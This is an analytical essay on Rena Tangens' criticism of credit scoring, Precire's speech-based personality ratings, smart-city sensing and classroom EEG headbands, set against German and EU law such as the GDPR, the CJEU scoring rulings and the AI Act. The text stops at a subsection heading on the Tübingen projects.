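# Rena Tangens' critique of algorithmic profiling and automated decisions about people

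## Who Rena Tangens is and the ideas her criticism rests on

Rena Tangens is a German artist and digital rights campaigner based in Bielefeld. She co-founded the association Digitalcourage in 1987 and is its policy director. Since 2000 she has also been on the jury of the German Big Brother Awards, negative prizes for organisations that violate people's privacy. In award speeches, talks and essays, she argues that systems which score and sort people are opaque, repeat old prejudice, weaken people's control over their own lives and leave nobody accountable. Her criticism draws on informational self-determination, the German constitutional idea that people have the right, in principle, to decide who may collect and use their personal data. European law also regulates automated decisions, but has done so in its present form only since 2018.

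She came to the subject through art. In 1984, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Rena Tangens*, she and her partner, known by the pseudonym padeluun, started Art d'Ameublement, a project inspired by the composer Erik Satie. It became a gallery where people with modems met. In *40 Years of the German Privacy Movement*, Tangens (2020) recalls a 1985 visit by members of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hacker association. They connected a home-made modem in a coffee mug to the telephone line and read the next day's news on the Washington Post's server. In 1987 the circle around the gallery founded FoeBuD, whose unwieldy full name parodied the language of the state telephone monopoly. The organisation renamed itself Digitalcourage in 2012.

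From 1989 the group ran BIONIC, a bulletin board system on which people exchanged private mail and public news. It used Zerberus, software that Tangens helped develop. Opening a mailbox required its owner's password, so the operators could not read private messages, and nobody could see who else was online unless that person had switched the feature on. Users paid a small monthly fee, and there was no advertising. Tangens later insists that a service can work without watching its users, and she had helped build one that did. It operated on a small scale, as the citizens' networks in the German-speaking countries had roughly 100,000 participants in the early 1990s. Commercial internet providers then took over the market, and by her account the group had to look for another way to pursue its aims. They found one in 1999, when a journalist called to ask why Germany had no Big Brother Awards.

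### The awards and their speeches

Privacy campaigners in Britain gave the first Big Brother Awards in 1998, and Germany followed in 2000. Rolf Gössner, a lawyer and a juror from the beginning, describes the procedure in *Datenkraken im Öffentlichen Dienst* (2021). Each round usually brings in more than a hundred nominations, some from insiders, and the jury picks the winners. Each juror researches a case and then delivers the speech on it at the ceremony in Bielefeld. The speech is called a *Laudatio* (here "citation"), the German word for a speech in praise of a prizewinner. Gössner puts the word in quotation marks because these speeches are meant to criticise the winner.

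The jury's members come from several organisations. BigBrotherAwards (2026) lists the jury for the ceremony of 25 September 2026 as Tangens, the lawyer Elisabeth Niekrenz, Frank Rosengart of the Chaos Computer Club and Thilo Weichert, a former data protection commissioner of the state of Schleswig-Holstein. A guest speaker and a youth group also contributed. The prizes have been annual for most of their history, but the organisers' *Credits und Danksagungen* (2026) announces the next ceremony for spring 2028.

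A citation therefore resembles a prosecution speech. The person who investigated the case also argues it, and no one speaks in the winner's defence unless the winner attends. The organisers invite winners about a week ahead, but few come. Tangens counts Microsoft in 2002, Deutsche Telekom in 2008 and the editor-in-chief of Zeit Online in 2019 among the exceptions. The speeches often name their sources and quote the winner's own material, so readers can check some of the claims.

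Tangens explained the grounds for awarding the prizes in an early interview with the artist Cornelia Sollfrank, recorded at a hacker camp in the Netherlands and published as *Nobody wants that honour* (Sollfrank, 2001). The grounds were proven abuse of data, an extension or new kind of surveillance, and the creation of a structure that makes new abuses possible, even if nobody has yet misused it. The jury also considered how widespread a practice was and how easily the public could understand it. Tangens told Sollfrank that enforcing the law is the job of the data protection authorities, while the awards could go to projects that comply with the letter of the law but still deserve objection.

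Her example was Payback, a loyalty card that then had 12 million members and whose partners included supermarkets, petrol stations, bookshops and an internet provider. Merging the partners' records produced a comprehensive profile of each customer, who had signed a form agreeing to it. In her view, that signature released the company from data protection law. This point matters for everything she wrote later because it shifts the argument from whether a company has consent to what that consent allows it to do.

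The effect of the awards is harder to establish. Tangens reports that after the Payback prize a consumer association sued the company, which had to recall its registration forms, and that the retailer Tchibo quietly stopped passing on customers' addresses some years after its own award. Both accounts come from an organiser of the awards, and the prizes may not have caused the changes. Her most detailed example is the retail group Metro, which won in 2003 for a trial of RFID chips, tiny radio tags that a scanner can read without the holder noticing. A few months later, campaigners found such chips hidden in the loyalty cards of about 12,000 customers. They told the press and demonstrated outside the shop, and Metro withdrew the cards. Even in this case, the discovery and publicity probably influenced Metro more than the award did.

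### The census judgment and what she takes from it

The legal background to Tangens' criticism is the right to informational self-determination. West Germany planned a census for 1983 with compulsory questions about housing, work and sources of income, and citizens complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. The court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) derived the right from two provisions of the constitution, on human dignity and on the free development of personality.

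The Federal Constitutional Court started from the fact that computers can store personal details indefinitely, retrieve them in seconds and combine them with other records into a nearly complete profile. The person described has little control over whether the profile is right or who uses it. The court therefore held that no item of data can any longer count as insignificant in itself. It also argued that people will try not to attract attention if they cannot tell what others know about them and worry that someone may record unconventional conduct and keep the record. For example, someone who expects the authorities to register those attending a demonstration may stay at home. This harms democracy as well as the individual, because a democracy depends on citizens who are willing to act and take part.

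The legislature may restrict this right for an overriding public interest, provided that a clear statute specifies what the data are for, the restriction is proportionate and there are safeguards against misuse. The judges upheld most of the census's data collection, subject to extra procedural rules, but voided the provisions that let statistical offices pass data to other authorities and compare them with the civil registers. Tangens writes that the ruling "prohibited" the 1983 census, which overstates the judgment. The practical outcome was still close to what she describes, because the census did not take place until 1987, with a revised questionnaire that kept personal details apart from the other answers.

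Her 2020 essay places this judgment in a longer history, beginning with the Nazi censuses of 1933 and 1939, which helped the regime to identify Jews, and the punch-card machines that IBM's German subsidiary supplied for the counting. She concludes that "not only the abuse, but also the legal use" of such data is a problem. She argues that turning people into figures makes it easier for those in power to forget their scruples about sorting and harming them. This history shows how a murderous state can use a register, but Tangens needs a further argument to show that a shop's customer file is dangerous.

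Tangens argued in an essay that nobody can take back data once they have handed them over. Harmless details can acquire a new meaning when they reach an employer or a health insurer, or when the political situation changes. The essay appeared in the Luxembourg magazine *forum* (2007) and in *Schwarzbuch Datenschutz*, a 2006 book on the awards that she edited with padeluun. To the objection that loyalty cards are voluntary and that responsible consumers can look after themselves, she replied that people trade their data for a half-per-cent discount because they do not know what the data are worth or what others will do with them. The 2020 essay adds a reason that would hold even for well-informed customers. If observation makes people cautious, everyone loses the ideas and criticism they would have offered, so privacy is not something each person can bargain away alone.

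Tangens goes further than the Court in two ways. The judges considered only cases in which the state compels people to disclose information, whereas she applies their reasoning to companies. They also wrote about what worried citizens "might" do, but in forum she states as fact that people under constant observation change their behaviour over time to suit those who evaluate their data. She cites no study for this. The claim is plausible for a police camera at a demonstration but much less obvious for a supermarket card, whose holders, as she says herself, mostly do not think about being watched.

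### From a score to a decision

Profiling is the automated processing of personal data to assess or predict someone's traits, behaviour or situation. Scoring is profiling that produces a number. An automated decision is one made without meaningful human involvement that has legal or similarly serious effects on a person. A loan application can involve all three. The bank asks a credit agency about the applicant. In Germany this is usually SCHUFA, a private company that holds data on about 68 million people, nearly the whole adult population, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026) by vzbv, the federation of consumer organisations. The agency compares the applicant's data with those of earlier borrowers. If 92 out of every 100 people with similar records repaid their loans, it reports a 92 per cent likelihood of repayment. If the bank's computer rejects everyone below 95 per cent, the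 applicant gets no loan, although by the agency's figures she would very probably have repaid it.

A bank employee could in principle look at her circumstances and overrule the rating. But the data protection authority of the German state of Baden-Württemberg observed that banks in practice treat a mediocre rating as an unquestionable fact and usually refuse the loan (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2021).

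In a brief footnote to the forum essay, Tangens lists ingredients of a credit score, among them age, city, neighbourhood and number of house moves. She notes that the agencies keep the exact combination secret, and concludes, "Scoring ist ein automatisiertes Vorurteilssystem" (scoring is an automated system of prejudice). This description of the method is defensible, because the applicant in the example is penalised for what eight strangers did. But a lender has to judge strangers somehow, and a statistical generalisation may be more accurate and less arbitrary than a branch manager's impression. The footnote gives no error rates and makes no comparison with human judgement, so it identifies an unfairness to individuals but doesn't show that scoring is worse than the alternative. According to BigBrotherAwards, the jury she sat on had already given the consulting company Informa a prize for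 credit scoring in 2001.

Tangens examined a scoring system in her citation of the German Insurers' Association, in *Consumer Protection (2006)* (Tangens, 2006). The insurers shared a "warnings" database of about 10 million entries, intended to uncover fraud. Her example is a student who has a car accident on a country road at night, with one witness, in a car registered to his mother. Each of those details added points on a secret scale. Above 60 points, the insurer classed the customer as suspicious and entered him in the database, along with the car's owner, the witness and the assessor. An insurer that later found the entry was supposed to telephone the company that made it and ask for details. In practice, she said, the entry alone was enough to bring a higher premium or a refusal.

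The association replied that customers had consented and that the data no longer related to a person because it was stored in coded form. Tangens answers the second point well by showing that a search for a name and a city returned similar-sounding names with addresses and sometimes dates of birth, which is enough to find someone. On consent, she compares a legal opinion written for the association with one written for the consumer federation. She sides with the federation's opinion, which found the consent clause invalid because customers were not properly informed. She gives no source for the 60-point threshold or for her account of what insurers did when they found an entry.

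That last allegation, that a mere indication had become the decision, describes the problem European judges faced in 2023. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection regulation, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. If the exception is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. A law that authorises such decisions must provide suitable safeguards. The word "solely" seemed to let companies avoid the rule, because a credit agency could say that it only calculates and the bank decides, while the bank could point to an employee who signs the letter.

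In *OQ v Land Hessen* (CJEU, 2023), a lender had refused credit based on a SCHUFA score, and the applicant wanted to know how the score was calculated. SCHUFA argued that any harm came from the lender's independent decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed and held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the third party "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract, in the words quoted by the National Law Review. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's protection, since the bank cannot explain the score and the agency, which can, would not have made a decision. The duties under Article 22 therefore fall on the agency as well as the lender, as the data protection lawyer Ruth Boardman notes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*.

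The ruling did not outlaw credit scoring. The Court sent the case back to the Wiesbaden administrative court to decide whether German law contains a valid exception. A score that a bank weighs lightly among other evidence also falls outside the rule. But the reasoning applies beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems also often prepare decisions that others formally take, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. Software that rates job applicants, the subject of Tangens' 2019 speech on the company Precire, is an obvious candidate for the same rule.

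The second ruling, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) of February 2025, concerns what the person may then learn. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of a negative automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. A company that invokes trade secrets must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests case by case and decides what must be disclosed.

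SCHUFA has since replaced its score. The new one uses 12 criteria instead of 250, IamExpat reports in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*. The criteria the article names, such as the age of the oldest bank contract and declined payments, concern financial history, unlike the neighbourhood and house moves in Tangens' footnote. SCHUFA calls the new score the world's first completely transparent score for credit checks, but in June 2026 vzbv was still reporting consumers' complaints about its transparency. Publishing the criteria largely answers the charge of secrecy that Tangens made in 2006. Her other charge, that using such a number means judging people by what others like them have done, applies to any statistical score, even one whose formula is public.

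## Speech analysis of job applicants and callers: the 2019 award to Precire

Tangens' fullest argument about AI that judges people concerns Precire Technologies of Aachen, whose software analysed the speech of job applicants and of people who telephone call centres. The company sold ratings of people's character, which are much harder to check than credit scores, since lenders can see whether borrowers later repay or default. According to BigBrotherAwards (2019), the ceremony at which she presented Precire with the award in the communications category took place on 8 June 2019.

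Tangens (2019) describes the procedure in *Communication*. A computer interviews the applicant by telephone, asking about a typical Sunday or the last holiday to keep them talking for 15 minutes, because the software analyses how people speak rather than what they say. The software then allegedly splits the recording into more than 500,000 components. It measures pitch, volume, speed and the length of pauses, and counts filler words and how often the speaker uses "I" or the impersonal "one". It compares these patterns with a database of people who have taken psychological tests, and gives the applicant the results of those who speak similarly. The journalist Eva Wolfangel tried it and scored 8 out of 9 for curiosity, 8 for agreeableness, 7 for sociability and 6 for willingness to take risks. The software also rated her communication style as reserved and found her "not very supportive".

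Precire reportedly had more than 100 corporate customers in Germany. Tangens names the recruitment agency Randstad, the insurer HDI, KPMG, Vodafone and IBM among them.

### Whether the ratings predict anything

Precire called its method scientifically sound and cited a book from the academic publisher Springer Gabler. Tangens responds by citing a review of the book by Uwe Kanning, a professor of business psychology in Osnabrück. Kanning found no independent research on the method. The algorithm was a trade secret, and the available studies were master's theses that relied on data from Precire. The journalist Bärbel Schwertfeger asked for the unpublished studies but did not get them. She also reported that an interested scientist was expected to sign a gagging contract, and that she received a lawyer's warning letter before her article appeared.

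Tangens concludes from this that there is no evidence that features of speech are directly related to job performance, or that the software's forecasts have any validity for applicants. She did not test the forecasts herself, and a lack of evidence does not prove them wrong. But Precire was selling the forecasts and held the data, so the burden of proof lay with the company.

A speech score that measures something real can still be nearly useless for hiring if what it measures is only weakly related to job performance. In an invented example, the score correlates 0.5 with a personality test, and the test correlates 0.2 with job performance, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. If the score is linked to performance only through the test, it correlates 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 with performance and explains the square of that, 1 per cent, of the variation in performance. If scores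 and performance both follow a normal distribution, about 53 of every 100 applicants with above-average scores would become above-average employees, compared with 50 of every 100 chosen at random. A vendor could truthfully advertise the 0.5, and an employer might mistake it for evidence that the score predicts job performance. The calculation is different where speech matters to the work itself, as it does for a telephone agent, but an employer can test for clear speech without a personality profile.

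Tangens also points to two contradictions in the company's case. Precire dismissed psychological tests because applicants guess the desired answers, yet it had trained its software on the results of such tests. It also described speech as unchangeable and as distinctive as DNA, while selling an app for training one's speech. The first contradiction is less damaging than it looks, because test subjects with no job at stake have little reason to flatter themselves. A company could in principle learn from their honest answers and apply the result to applicants. The second is more serious, because if people can train their speech, applicants can learn to speak in the way the software scores highly, and the software loses its supposed advantage over a questionnaire.

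Her comparison of Wolfangel's profile with a magazine horoscope relies on the Barnum effect, people's tendency to recognise themselves in vague, mildly flattering descriptions that would fit almost anyone. The effect may explain why managers who try such software on themselves are impressed. It is a weaker argument against the ratings, because a score out of nine can differ from person to person and "not very supportive" is unflattering. A better test would be to give people their own profile and a stranger's and ask which is theirs.

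She also argues that the software mostly finds correlations without causes, and that these may be pure chance. Tangens (2019) writes in the German original of *Kategorie Kommunikation* that if a company's three most successful employees all had size 44 feet, the computer would recommend only managers with size 44 feet. The example conflates a small sample with the lack of a cause. Three employees are too few to establish any pattern, but a larger sample would fix that. A correlation without a cause can still predict well if it holds up in new data. The example supports a stronger objection than the one she draws from it. Few women wear size 44, so the rule would exclude nearly all of them, although nobody had entered sex as a criterion. A measure of vocal pitch could have the same effect.

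### The objective machine and the biased recruiter

Precire's service for selecting managers shows how this can happen. The company analysed speeches by board members of 30 companies in the DAX, Germany's leading share index, on the theory that someone who sounds like them might make a good manager. The board members had not done Precire's telephone interview, so the company used speeches from YouTube. It was therefore comparing applicants' improvised chat about the weekend with prepared addresses to shareholders or the press. The method also lacks a control group. Without recordings of managers who failed, nobody can tell which features are associated with success and which are simply common among people of that age, sex and background.

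Tangens worries most about what would happen if employers used the method anyway, because she argues that selecting people by similarity can only produce more of the same. A Precire advertisement promised someone who fits in with the team and showed a man in a grey suit and red tie welcoming another man dressed the same way.

Thomas Belker, who became Precire's chief executive five weeks before the award, had previously been in charge of personnel at Talanx, an insurance group that used Precire. He argued that the program saved time and money and was also fairer, because a machine has no unconscious prejudices: "It does not care if someone is a man or a woman." Dirk Gratzel, a co-founder, considered a machine much less prone to error than a recruiter. Tangens calls this naive, because people with their own values write the software and the reference group defines what counts as normal or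 good. Her answer to Belker is convincing on this point, since a program with no feelings about women can still rate them lower for sounding unlike a board member.

Whether a recruiter would do better than the software remains open. Human interviewers also have prejudices, which Tangens mentions in only one sentence, and older research found that rules often predict better than unaided judgement. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel et al., 2013) pooled studies in which experts and a formula used the same information about applicants. The formula's predictions correlated 0.44 with later job performance, compared with 0.28 for the experts' judgements. A formula gives test results the same weight for every applicant, whereas people vary the weight from case to case. But these findings concern how to combine information that already has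 some value, and they do not support using an unproven input such as the sound of a voice.

In a more recent study, *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made all the hiring decisions. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer, 18 per cent more likely to start the job and 17 per cent more likely to still be in it after 30 days. Of those given a choice, 78 per cent chose the AI. Roughly half as many applicants reported sex discrimination after an AI interview as after a human one.

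These results are evidence against the unease about talking to a computer that Tangens' opening scene appeals to, but they do not vindicate Precire. In the experiment, the AI asked job-related questions and a person judged the answers, whereas Precire's computer collected a speech sample and inferred the speaker's character from it.

A study of faces comes closer to what Precire did. In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Marius Guenzel and colleagues (2025) used AI to infer five standard personality traits from photographs of 96,000 MBA graduates. The inferred traits predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and their seniority. This result makes it harder to dismiss all such correlations as no better than star signs, as Tangens does. But it also gives some force to her other argument, because if schools and employers have favoured people who look a certain way,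 a rating that predicts who got ahead will carry that preference into the next round of hiring.

Tangens considers prejudice by algorithm more dangerous than the human kind, because people who believe computers are objective don't recognise it. She says prejudices go into an "algorithmic washing-machine" and come out looking respectable, and the employer can say that the computer made the selection and nobody knows why. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) provide some experimental support in *No Thoughts Just AI*, for which they asked 528 people to screen CVs for 16 occupations. Without AI advice, or with unbiased advice, participants selected candidates of different ethnic groups at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. The participants were not filling real vacancies and the researchers had built in the bias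 on purpose, but the result still weakens the usual reassurance that a human being takes the final decision.

Speech analysis software is less dangerous than a recruiter in one respect, because an auditor can feed it the same recording at a higher pitch and see whether the rating changes. Nobody can run that experiment on a human interviewer. But the test requires access to the software, and Precire kept its method secret. If such a rating counts as an automated decision, the European Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on trade secrets would now make it harder for a company to withhold all explanation.

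Tangens accepts that applicants could decline the telephone test, but asks how free their consent is when they badly want the job. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires anyone assessing an employee's consent to consider how dependent the person is on the employer, and treats applicants as employees for this purpose. A right to refuse gives little protection to applicants who expect refusal to end their application. An employer would have a stronger case that consent was free if it offered an equally good interview with a person and did not penalise those who chose it.

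### Callers and the confidentiality of the spoken word

Precire also sold its analysis to call centres. Tangens doubts that software can predict whether someone suits a job, but she accepts that it can detect a caller's dialect, emotions, insecurity or stress, and she considers that ability dangerous.

As Tangens describes it, the call centre apparently records callers and sends the recording to a Precire server, which analyses it during the conversation and suggests to the agent what to say or offer next. The software supposedly distinguishes a customer angry enough to cancel from one who only wants a discount. She likens this to a psychologist whispering in the agent's ear. Gratzel had mentioned other questions such analysis might answer, such as whether a health insurance customer is depressed or a claimant is lying. The caller negotiates with a company that may know more about her state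 of mind than she wanted to reveal, while she learns nothing comparable about the company. This conflicts directly with informational self-determination. The objection holds even if the analysis is imperfect, since an insurer that wrongly suspects a nervous caller of lying also harms her.

The legal claim is less secure. The grounds for the award describe the analysis as "probably illegal", but the passage on call centres states without qualification that it violates the secrecy of telecommunications and section 201 of the Criminal Code. Section 201 makes it an offence to record someone's private speech without authority, or to use such a recording or pass it on, so it would cover a call centre that records secretly. However, many callers hear an announcement that the company may record the call to improve quality, and those who agree have authorised the recording. The dispute is then whether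 "quality" covers an analysis of their emotions. Tangens cites no judgment on this point. She calls for proceedings and suggests that the data protection commissioner of North Rhine-Westphalia could start them. She does not mention that prosecutors generally need a complaint from the victim to pursue this offence, which someone who does not know about the analysis will not make. She advises callers to say clearly at the start that they do not want a recording.

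### How Precire replied and what became of it

After the jury had told Precire about the award, a man from the company rang Tangens. Digitalcourage's *Jahrbuch 20* describes the call in a passage that Tangens co-wrote, so it gives her side. The caller refused to give his name. He said that in call centres Precire analysed "only" emotions, not personality, and that it was careful about data protection and did not give the call centres the software. He also denied that the company claimed to detect lying for insurers, although Gratzel had talked about this in interviews. A written statement signed by Belker followed, making similar points.

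Tangens took the call as confirmation that call centres were using the software, which she had previously known only from advertising. She also inferred that the analysis must run on Precire's own computers, and that call centres were therefore passing data to a third party without telling callers. The inference about the computers is reasonable. Whether Precire was legally a third party depends on the contract, because under the GDPR a company that processes data solely on a client's instructions is not one. The client must still tell people which recipients, or kinds of recipient, receive their data, so her complaint that callers were not informed still holds.

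According to VIER's *Change of name* (2021), the company changed its name to VIER Precire in July 2021. Its managing director also ran VIER, a communications company in Hanover. The technology is still on offer. According to VIER's undated brochure *Speech Impact*, the product derives 29 psychological results from spoken or written language and helps recruiters identify suitable applicants through "objective additions to the selection process". The company bases it on a preliminary study with more than 4,175 participants and a main study with more than 25,000, who supplied over 38 million ratings.

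These are much larger numbers than a handful of master's theses, but sample size does not answer Kanning's objection. The brochure reports no correlation with job performance and names no independent replication. VIER also advertises the product as a measure of the "impact" of someone's language, but accurately predicting how speech comes across to listeners may reveal little about how the speaker will do the job. Some of the figures are hard to interpret. According to the brochure, the model has more than 110 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whereas according to VIER's product page, the software breaks language down into over 110 million "building blocks". On the same page, a personnel manager at the energy company RWE recalls that managers were fascinated by such detailed and accurate results from a short test, but people also react this way to Barnum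 descriptions.

### The ban she demanded and the rules the EU adopted

Tangens ended the speech by demanding that legislators ban the use of speech analysis and AI to assess personality, emotions and motivation. She named no exceptions and did not limit the ban to employment, so taken literally it would also cover medical software that analyzes speech for signs of depression.

The EU has since banned some of this kind of analysis. Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited AI systems that infer a person's emotions "in the areas of workplace and education institutions", except for medical or safety reasons (quoted in Technology's Legal Edge, *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace*, 2025). The European Commission's guidelines of the same month extend "workplace" to recruitment, so an employer may not use software to detect anxiety in an applicant's voice.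 The guidelines limit the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data such as the voice or face, which leaves out the analysis of written text.

Callers get less protection. Under the guidelines, a call centre may not track its agents' emotions by voice, but the ban does not stop it from tracking its customers' anger or impatience. The Act classifies such systems as high-risk and requires the company using them to inform the people concerned. It therefore addresses Tangens' complaint that callers are analysed without their knowledge, but it does not meet her demand to forbid the analysis.

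The ban also does not cover lasting character traits such as curiosity, agreeableness and willingness to take risks, because they are not emotions. Most of the styles in VIER's brochure, such as "cooperative" or "competitive", seem to be traits too. But traits and emotions are less clearly separated in the technology. The Austrian Parliament's *Emotionserkennung als Hoffnungsgebiet für KI?* (2024) treats the prediction of emotional states, preferences and personality traits from faces, speech and text as a single field, and VIER has marketed a nearly identical product under the name Emotion Analytics.

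Software that evaluates applicants' character is instead subject to the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Providers must examine their data for bias, document the system's accuracy and make human oversight possible. Employers must tell applicants that they are using it, and a rejected applicant can ask what part it played in the decision. Breaches can lead to fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, according to Taylor Wessing's *Die KI-Verordnung aus HR-Sicht* (2024). But providers of hiring software assess their own compliance, and they must show the documentation to the authorities on request but need not publish it. A company could therefore meet these duties without the independent research that Kanning found missing.

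The rules for hiring systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments the Commission proposed in November 2025, moves the date to 2 December 2027. Until then, applicants have to rely mainly on the GDPR, including Article 22 where the software effectively makes the decision. Baker McKenzie's *The EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) adds that employers using AI on personal data will almost certainly have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people concerned.

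## Measuring and steering pupils, city residents and device users: the awards of 2018, 2020 and 2024

Tangens' case against Precire depended largely on its ratings being unreliable. In three other award citations, she discusses systems that watch or guide people in the street, in class and at home. She argues that people who are constantly corrected lose the habit of deciding for themselves, an objection that would hold even if the technology worked perfectly.

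### The smart city

The 2018 award in the "PR and Marketing" category went to the concept of the "smart city". IBM had introduced the slogan "smart planet" in 2008, and by 2018 companies such as Siemens, Cisco and Huawei were offering cities networked technology for traffic, the environment and public safety. Tangens begins *PR & Marketing (2018)* with a new type of street light that contains a camera, pedestrian recognition, a number plate scanner, environmental sensors, a microphone that detects gunshots and a location beacon. She says that if a city adds face recognition and WiFi receivers that locate smartphones, nobody will be able to take a single step unwatched.

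She asks her audience to imagine that full combination, but she also gives concrete examples from Dutch cities. Enschede tracked people through their phones. A phone with WiFi switched on transmits an identifier, the MAC address, which receivers around the city can log. Anyone with these records can see that the same phone went from the station to the market, and how often, without knowing the owner's name. Many newer phones change the identifier regularly, which makes this harder. The city's traffic app gave people a day's free parking for walking, cycling or taking the bus, and according to the small print it sent their movements to a company called Mobidot. In Eindhoven, street lights in a nightlife district had WiFi trackers, cameras and microphones intended to detect aggression, and the city planned to start spraying orange scent in spring 2018 to calm people down. Utrecht monitored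 young people in the street to learn their ages, whether they knew each other and whether they were likely to cause trouble.

Tangens says that cities are selling "things that they don't own", namely their residents' data and, with it, their privacy, autonomy and liberty. Residents also lose democratic control, because companies treat the data as trade secrets and often refuse access even to the city that hired them, and the contracts are confidential. By her account, Utrecht had started 80 "smart" projects since 2014 and no longer knew what was happening where. The loss of democratic control is her strongest point in the speech because it doesn't depend on a theory of how surveillance affects people. A council can't supervise the use of data it can't see, and residents can't avoid the street as easily as they can leave a loyalty card at home.

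Her Chinese examples are less reliable as a forecast. She says that jaywalkers in Shenzhen lose points on a "social score" that decides whether they get a flat, a job or a university place. China had local pilot schemes and official blacklists at the time, but no single national score with such effects. The surveillance of Muslims in Xinjiang, which she also cites, is real and severe. It shows what a repressive government can do with the equipment, but not what a Dutch council would do with it.

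Tangens then sets all these dangers aside and supposes that nobody can hack the system, the state wants only the best for its residents and the companies never misuse the data. Traffic lights turn green at the right moment, there is always a parking space, and algorithms work out what people want before they know it themselves. She still objects that people need effort, chance and the opportunity to make mistakes to train their "moral muscle". This argument is too broad if it applies to every convenience, since looking for a parking space does not make anyone a better person. It is stronger where the city tries to influence conduct, as with the scent in Eindhoven, which works on people without giving them a reason to behave differently.

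Supporters of urban sensing emphasise its practical benefits. A 2018 conference programme from KIT, a university in Karlsruhe, announced a talk by a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on "sensing" cities, with applications in mobility, water and environmental quality. Many of these uses do not require identifying anyone. A nitrogen oxide sensor needs no camera, and a wire loop under the road can count cars without reading their number plates. Tangens' criticism is therefore compatible with much urban technology, although she does not make this distinction herself.

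Tangens wondered how Ann Cavoukian, a former Canadian privacy commissioner, would reconcile privacy with a district that Google's sister company Sidewalk Labs was planning in Toronto. Cavoukian resigned from the project in October 2018 because the company would not guarantee that all participants would remove identifying details from data as they collected it. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the district in 2020, citing economic uncertainty during the pandemic.

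According to the awards site's *„Smart“ Cities und die Zukunft der Städte* (2018), the pedestrians' association FUSS e.V. quoted the speech in a guide for local authorities in July 2018. Tangens was also speaking at conferences on the subject and working on a book planned for early 2019. The site mentions no city that changed its plans as a result.

### Headbands and eye tracking in class

Pupils are less able than pedestrians to avoid being measured, because they have to attend school. The 2020 education award went jointly to BrainCo, a company with offices in the United States and China, and the Leibniz science campus in Tübingen. The campus is a research partnership between the university and the Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM), which studies learning with media.

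BrainCo sold a headband that records an electroencephalogram (EEG), the faint voltages that active brain cells produce at the scalp. Doctors usually attach EEG electrodes with gel, but the headband uses dry ones, so a pupil can put it on quickly. Software converts the signal into an attention score. Such devices commonly compare the strength of slower and faster waves, since some slower waves tend to be stronger when people relax. Tangens writes in *Education (2020)* that a light on the forehead shows blue for relaxed, yellow for attentive and red for highly focused, and that the headband also sends the data to the teacher's computer. The system also compares each pupil with the rest of the class. A pupil concentrating on rhymes for a song may score highly, but her attention will not rise and fall with her classmates'.

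Eye tracking uses an infrared camera to follow the eyes and calculate where they are pointing. A program can then detect which paragraph a pupil has skipped, but not whether she understood the paragraphs she looked at.

Tangens doubts that EEG measures attention reliably, because small movements of the eyes or facial muscles disturb the signal. In her footnotes, she quotes a former employee who complained on a jobs website that the measurements were "extremely noisy". An anonymous review is poor evidence, but the technical objection is sound, and children in a classroom move a lot. DIPF's *EiKlar*, a German research project on portable EEG in class, notes that researchers still use such methods almost exclusively in tightly controlled laboratory conditions. The signal is also hard to interpret, because some of the waves associated with relaxation can become stronger when people concentrate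 on something in their heads.

The comparison with classmates has some scientific basis. Suzanne Dikker and colleagues (2017) recorded portable EEG from 12 high school pupils during 11 lessons and found that their brain activity was more alike when they reported being more engaged. This result, from a small group over a semester, does not show that a headband can identify a daydreamer at a given moment.

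An invented example shows why this difference matters. In a class of 25, 5 pupils are daydreaming, and a headband classifies 80 per cent of daydreamers and 80 per cent of attentive pupils correctly. It flags 4 of the 5 daydreamers and 4 of the 20 attentive pupils, so half of those it flags were listening. If a dull passage in the lesson increases the number of daydreamers to 10, the headband flags 8 of them and 3 of the 15 others, raising the total from 8 to 11. The teacher can see from the total that attention fell during the passage, but would often blame the wrong child by relying on individual flags.

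Who sees which figures therefore matters, and the accounts conflict. Tangens says that the system records everything and that teachers, school managers and parents can look at it. BrainCo had answered similar criticism in 2019, after photographs of pupils wearing the headbands at a primary school in Jinhua caused an outcry. According to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese primary school stops using headbands to study pupils’ concentration levels*, the company insisted that teachers received only the average score and that parents could not see the reports. Its founder, Han Bicheng, told Li (2019), in *BrainCo Boss Says Neuro Headgear Is for Helping Kids Learn, Not Surveillance*, that the device "doesn't have a monitoring function", but also that it let teachers adapt their methods to pupils' engagement in real time. If every pupil had a light on their forehead, anyone in the room could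 read it, so the promise about averages would be almost meaningless.

The school had 50 headbands, a gift from a former pupil who had invested in BrainCo, and children wore them once a week. A local education official said the headbands had improved concentration and the mood in class, but the education bureau ordered the school to stop using them. The order came almost a year before the award, and Tangens does not mention it when she says Chinese schools are testing the technology. She is right that sellers were also targeting Germany. In advertising for a trade fair in Karlsruhe, the German-language supplier Mindtecstore (2020) described BrainCo's products as aimed particularly at schools and teachers.

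#### The Tübingen projects and the charge of drill

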